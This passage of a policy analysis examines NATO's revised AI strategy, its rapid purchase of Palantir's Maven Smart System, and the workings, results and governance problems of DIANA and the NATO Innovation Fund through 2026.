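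NATO began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to complete it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It does not appear to have published a finished version. In its July 2024 summary of its revised AI strategy, NATO still wrote of the need to develop a baseline recommendation of best practices in testing and certification.

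The revision, which came two months before Geoană left office, kept the six principles unchanged. Its main concern was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound, and which NATO said it was vital to use, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The 2021 strategy had six desired outcomes and the new one has nine:

- more AI projects for NATO's own use, in line with the principles
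- measurable steps to build AI into national forces through NATO's defence planning
- a workforce with the skills to use AI
- more standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible use
- a better understanding of AI, including how rivals might use it
- the main parts of an alliance-wide testing system, using test centres linked to DIANA
- AI systems that work together across the alliance
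- a larger part in shaping international norms
- ways to deal with combinations of AI and other new technologies

Several of these outcomes address Cormann's point that standards must be put into practice. They also show how much was left to do, since the 2021 summary had already promised test centres and best practices. The revised strategy lists accountability when humans and machines work together as an issue that merits attention, so the Allies knew that promising "clear human responsibility" had not settled it. NATO now hoped to make "an increased contribution" on norms, a much more modest aim than setting a gold standard.

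### Maven and NATO's practice since 2025

NATO made its best-known AI purchase six months after Geoană left. Its technology agency, NCIA, finalised the deal for the Maven Smart System with the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software combines military data and applies several kinds of AI to it, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots. NATO's operational command uses it to combine intelligence, plan operations, support targeting and speed up decisions. It therefore does the kind of sorting that Geoană described to the European Parliament, and also helps with decisions that can lead to deaths.

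NATO acquired Maven six months after stating the requirement, making it one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. The Allies agreed to buy from a single supplier without a competition, and a spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes that nine NATO countries were already using the system. By August 2025 staff in Norway were training to use it in exercises, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

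NATO had ethical principles for AI and still bought Maven quickly. That fits Geoană's view that the two are compatible, but the principles may have had little influence on the purchase. In its announcement, the agency promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the six principles. In 2021 NATO committed to appropriate risk or impact assessments before deploying AI. It may have done these for Maven, but the public cannot check without published results. The reliability principle is also hard to apply to a system with so many functions, because each use needs its own definition and tests. A vice admiral quoted by Janes said that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do, and that AI should support decisions under clear constraints.

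In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (July 2026), NATO's leaders said they were building a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration's sentence on this work has no qualifier about responsible use.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. According to ICDS, the Pentagon's new AI strategy prioritises speed and rejects regulatory constraints, whereas European governments want to know how to use AI safely and accountably.

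Geoană expected the main resistance to NATO's standard to come from China and Russia. A change in US policy matters more in practice because European forces buy American systems. ICDS writes that Europeans had assumed these systems would continue to comply with the agreed principles. If they can no longer assume this, they will have to write the principles into contracts and test the systems themselves.

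## DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund: getting technology from start-ups

Geoană also wanted the Allies to buy from a wider range of companies. Geoană (2022) told the NATO Edge conference that armed forces used to work with a few huge contractors on projects that cost billions and ran for years or even decades. He accepted that this still suited some projects, but said innovation now came more often from smaller companies, start-ups and universities.

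Start-ups struggle to sell to armed forces largely because the buying process is so slow. A defence ministry may need years to test a product, find money for it and sign a contract, while a start-up may have enough cash for only a year. Many start-ups fail after building a prototype but before anyone pays for the product, a period investors call the "valley of death". Geoană presented two new NATO bodies as ways to help start-ups survive it. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) offers them grants, advice and places to test their products, and the NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in them.

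Geoană gave the example of a NATO exercise off Portugal in September 2022, the month when explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The exercise tested undersea drones that could guard against such sabotage, many of them from small start-ups. "This is what DIANA will do," he said. But these start-ups had reached the exercise without DIANA, and taking part did not guarantee that anyone would buy their drones. DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund are worth having if they lead to such purchases.

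### How DIANA works

NATO's leaders decided to launch DIANA at their Brussels summit on 14 June 2021. As NATO DIANA describes its main programme, a company goes through these steps:

1. DIANA publishes a set of challenges, each describing a military problem. The six for 2027 include human survivability and the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles, according to NATO DIANA (2026).
2. Companies from Allied countries send in a short proposal, and evaluators score it on technical grounds.
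3. Those that pass write a longer proposal, which must also cover military usefulness and commercial prospects.
4. The remaining companies present their ideas to an expert panel by video.
5. The winners join a six-month programme and receive €100,000 each.
6. A few then move on to a second stage, called Mission Track, with up to €300,000 more.

DIANA pays the €100,000 before the programme starts and takes no shares in return. It assigns each company to one of 16 accelerator sites, where mentors explain how defence ministries buy things and how to raise private money. Companies do not have to move there, but they may have to make up to six trips, which they must fund themselves once the grant runs out. They can also test their products against the needs of military users at more than 200 test centres. These details come from NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*.

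DIANA fills only part of the gap Geoană described. He named universities as a main source of new technology, but DIANA does not accept proposals from them, so researchers must form a company or work with one. It also excludes ideas that have not yet worked in a laboratory, which makes sense for a body that wants products soon but leaves the earliest stage of development to others.

DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service, which came later, addresses the valley of death most directly. An Ally tells DIANA what it needs, and DIANA finds a suitable company and can sign a contract on the Ally's behalf. If the prototype works, the Ally can buy the product without another competition, according to NATO. In June 2025 NATO's leaders set a goal of getting new technology into their armed forces within 24 months.

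### How the fund differs

DIANA gives grants, whereas the NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund. It buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few large successes will pay for many failures. It also invests in other venture funds, which choose their own companies. Allies that choose to join each contribute money.

Geoană promised that professional investors would run the NATO Innovation Fund on market terms, "unshackled by traditional government bureaucracy". He said the fund would show private investors promising areas and draw in more of their money, rather than compete with them.

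In practice, governments kept a large role. *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025), an investigation by Sifted, a news outlet that covers European start-ups, describes how the countries committed their money, a board took office, and the countries then voted on the partners who would choose investments. In most venture firms, the partners choose one another. About half the fund's backers are defence ministries, and the others include state-owned investment firms.

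The fund must earn commercial returns, strengthen weaker start-up scenes and supply useful military technology. These goals can conflict, since the most profitable company may be in Munich when Romania most needs the investment. An anonymous person close to the fund told Sifted that most countries were trying to force it to invest at home. This is plausible because governments that put in public money have reason to want some of it invested in their own countries.

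### Keeping hostile money out

A start-up short of cash may accept money from almost anyone, and a shareholder may gain access to its plans or a say in its decisions. This was part of Geoană's concern about technology theft. At the American AI summit in July 2021, he said DIANA would screen investors and build a "trusted capital database" so that funding came from secure and reliable sources. A year later he described the NATO Innovation Fund itself as "trusted capital".

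DIANA now requires applicants to declare where they are headquartered and who owns and controls them. This can reveal a hostile owner at the start, if the company answers truthfully. It offers less protection against an investor who arrives two years later, when the company has outgrown its grant and needs much more money. A list of vetted investors would be most useful at that point.

### Were they on time?

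In September 2021 Geoană told the Bulgarian conference that NATO aimed to have both bodies in place by its Madrid summit in June 2022. Two weeks before that summit, he told start-ups and investors that leaders would give the "final go ahead" in Madrid and that both should be fully operational in 2023, according to NATO's transcript. In October 2022 he again said they would go live in 2023.

The later forecast was roughly right. Twenty-three Allies named the fund's first investment team in July 2023 (NATO Innovation Fund, *NATO Allies appoint investment team to manage billion euro deep tech fund*, 2023), and the fund began operating that year. DIANA opened its first challenges in June 2023, and its first companies started work in January 2024. The plan had slipped by about a year, a modest delay for two new bodies that needed so many governments to agree.

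Canada took much longer to join the fund. It announced its intention in 2023 and became the 25th member, and the first from North America, on 21 November 2026, according to *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026), from Canada's Department of National Defence. Dina (2026) reports in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* that Canada's €64.6 million brought total commitments to more than €1.1 billion.

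### What DIANA has delivered

DIANA accepted 44 companies in 2024, 73 in 2025 and 150 for 2026, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*. The 2026 group came from 24 countries (NATO DIANA, 2025). DIANA chose them from more than 3,600 proposals, and 15 of the 150 went on to Mission Track (NATO DIANA, 2026), compared with 14 companies in 2025 (NATO DIANA, 2025). Because the first stage doubled in size while Mission Track barely grew, a company's chance of reaching the larger grant fell from about one in five to one in ten.

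These figures measure interest and effort. Contracts with defence ministries are better evidence, and DIANA has announced several:

| Announced | Company | Customer | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lobster Robotics | Dutch defence ministry | A prototype |
| December 2025 | MyLanguage | British defence ministry | A trial of voice translation that works offline, for medical operations |
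| April 2026 | HonuWorx | Canada's defence research agency | An engineering study |
| May 2026 | Microamp | United Kingdom | Advanced 5G technology |
| May 2026 | A maker of quantum encryption | Danish defence ministry | Equipment installed in the ministry |

The Dutch contract appears in NATO DIANA's *DIANA at the NATO Summit*, the translation trial in NATO DIANA (2025), the Canadian study in NATO DIANA (2026) and the last two in NATO DIANA's *Press & Media*. Ministries are clearly willing to make deals with DIANA's companies, but the first three deals are for a prototype, a trial and a study, and the Danish equipment is in a government building. None of the five is evidence that soldiers in several countries routinely use a product DIANA supported.

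It is arguably too early to expect more from DIANA, since companies in the first group have had less than three years and military equipment often takes longer. Ukraine may help to speed things up. According to NATO (2026), Ukraine and DIANA agreed on 29 October 2026 to develop and test technology together, which could give start-ups access to people who know what works in the current war.

DIANA's yearly cycle is slow for a start-up. A company that met the July 2026 deadline will start in January 2027 and finish the first stage about a year after applying. DIANA now also runs quicker contests for mature products, which skip the accelerator programme. It took less than three months to choose ten companies for the first of these in 2026. James Appathurai, DIANA's interim head in 2025, described his goal as "more defence, more NATO, and more rapid adoption", according to DSEI, a British arms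 fair. DIANA, which is trying to change how 32 governments buy equipment, still had only an acting head in September 2026.

### The fund's investments and its troubles

By June 2025 the fund had made more than 16 deals. The start-ups it backed included the German rocket maker Isar Aerospace, the robotics company ARX Robotics and iComat, a British maker of new materials. In July 2026 it announced investments in the start-up Greenjets and in Expeditions Fund II, a €197 million defence technology fund.

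Four of the five founding partners who chose the fund's investments left between July 2024 and August 2025. *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025) reports that the fund recruited replacements from BMW and a Dutch venture firm. One departed partner took legal action over pay, according to Sifted.

The fund's chair, Klaus Hommels, also faced allegations of a conflict of interest. He had founded Lakestar, a venture firm that had invested in both Isar and ARX and was reportedly raising its own defence fund. The fund denied that board members had improper influence over its investments, and Fiona Murray, then its vice chair, said the board had managed any conflicts. One person in the industry pointed out that there are few European rocket makers to invest in, so some overlap was likely. In September 2025 Murray replaced Hommels as chair, and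 he moved to lead a new advisory council, as NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced.

Murray attributed the departures to normal turnover in a new organisation that had quickly hired five people who had never worked together. That could reasonably explain one or two departures, but four in little over a year suggests that the structure contributed too, because neither the partners nor the board had fully chosen the arrangement they worked under. Geoană had promised "a world-class team of venture capitalists", but venture capitalists of that standing are used to choosing their colleagues and owning part of their firm, and the fund didn't let them do either.

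The fund is also small, as Geoană acknowledged in 2022 when he said it was "not big in size". European start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, according to NATO Innovation Fund (2026). Even if the fund spent all its money within five years, it would invest little more than €200 million a year, about 3 percent of that amount. DIANA's grants are smaller still, totalling at most €19.5 million for the whole 2026 group.

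Geoană replied that the fund would attract private money. Investment in such start-ups did rise by 55 percent in 2025, but the war in Ukraine and higher defence budgets would probably have caused a large rise anyway. The stronger case for the fund is that it can invest where private money is scarce. Dina (2026) reports in *AVP and Earlybird launch €500M European defence fund* that the United States was still attracting 85 percent of defence technology funding in NATO countries in June 2026. According to NATO Innovation Fund (2026), the fund appointed a partner that month to build up investment in countries with too little capital. This work is close to what Geoană wanted for the smaller and newer Allies.

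The United States and France have not joined the fund, and it does not invest in start-ups there. Lunden (2026) explains in *NATO Innovation Fund appoints a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson* that the fund also requires its start-ups to have both civilian and military customers. Civilian sales can keep a company in business while a ministry decides whether to buy, but the rule excludes firms that make only weapons, at a time when many new firms of this kind are appearing.

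On 4 November 2026 the North Atlantic Council discussed the fund with its leaders. Isar's chief executive and a co-founder of Expeditions also took part, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026). The fund had backed both organisations. Later that month Ari Jónsson, who became the fund's president in April, said the next step was to speed up adoption of what start-ups were making. Geoană had described the same problem in Chicago five years earlier.

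### The test centres and responsible AI

NATO's revised AI strategy also relies on DIANA's test centres. NATO wants test facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the six principles. In 2022 Geoană said that Romania would host two centres, one for hypersonic technology and one for AI at the Politehnica University of Bucharest, where he had studied. The whole network had just over 50 centres at the time.

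A test centre could check the invented photo-sorting tool described earlier by running it on photographs where experts already know the answer, counting the vehicles it misses in snow and in summer, and making sure that staff can switch it off. These tests would cover much of reliability, bias mitigation and governability. The armed force using the tool would still have to decide who is responsible for a missed rocket launcher.

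DIANA's companies can use the centres but do not have to, and they must compete for extra money to pay for tests. DIANA's listed selection criteria cover technical quality, military relevance and commercial prospects, but not responsible use. Adding it would take little effort and would give start-ups a reason to think about the principles while their products are still easy to change.

The quicker contests make this more pressing. The first builds on NATO's Maven system and is for tools that help commanders make decisions (NATO DIANA, 2026). Companies in these contests skip the accelerator programme, through which DIANA normally offers its test centres. NATO and the Allies that buy the tools may therefore have to arrange any testing against the six principles themselves.
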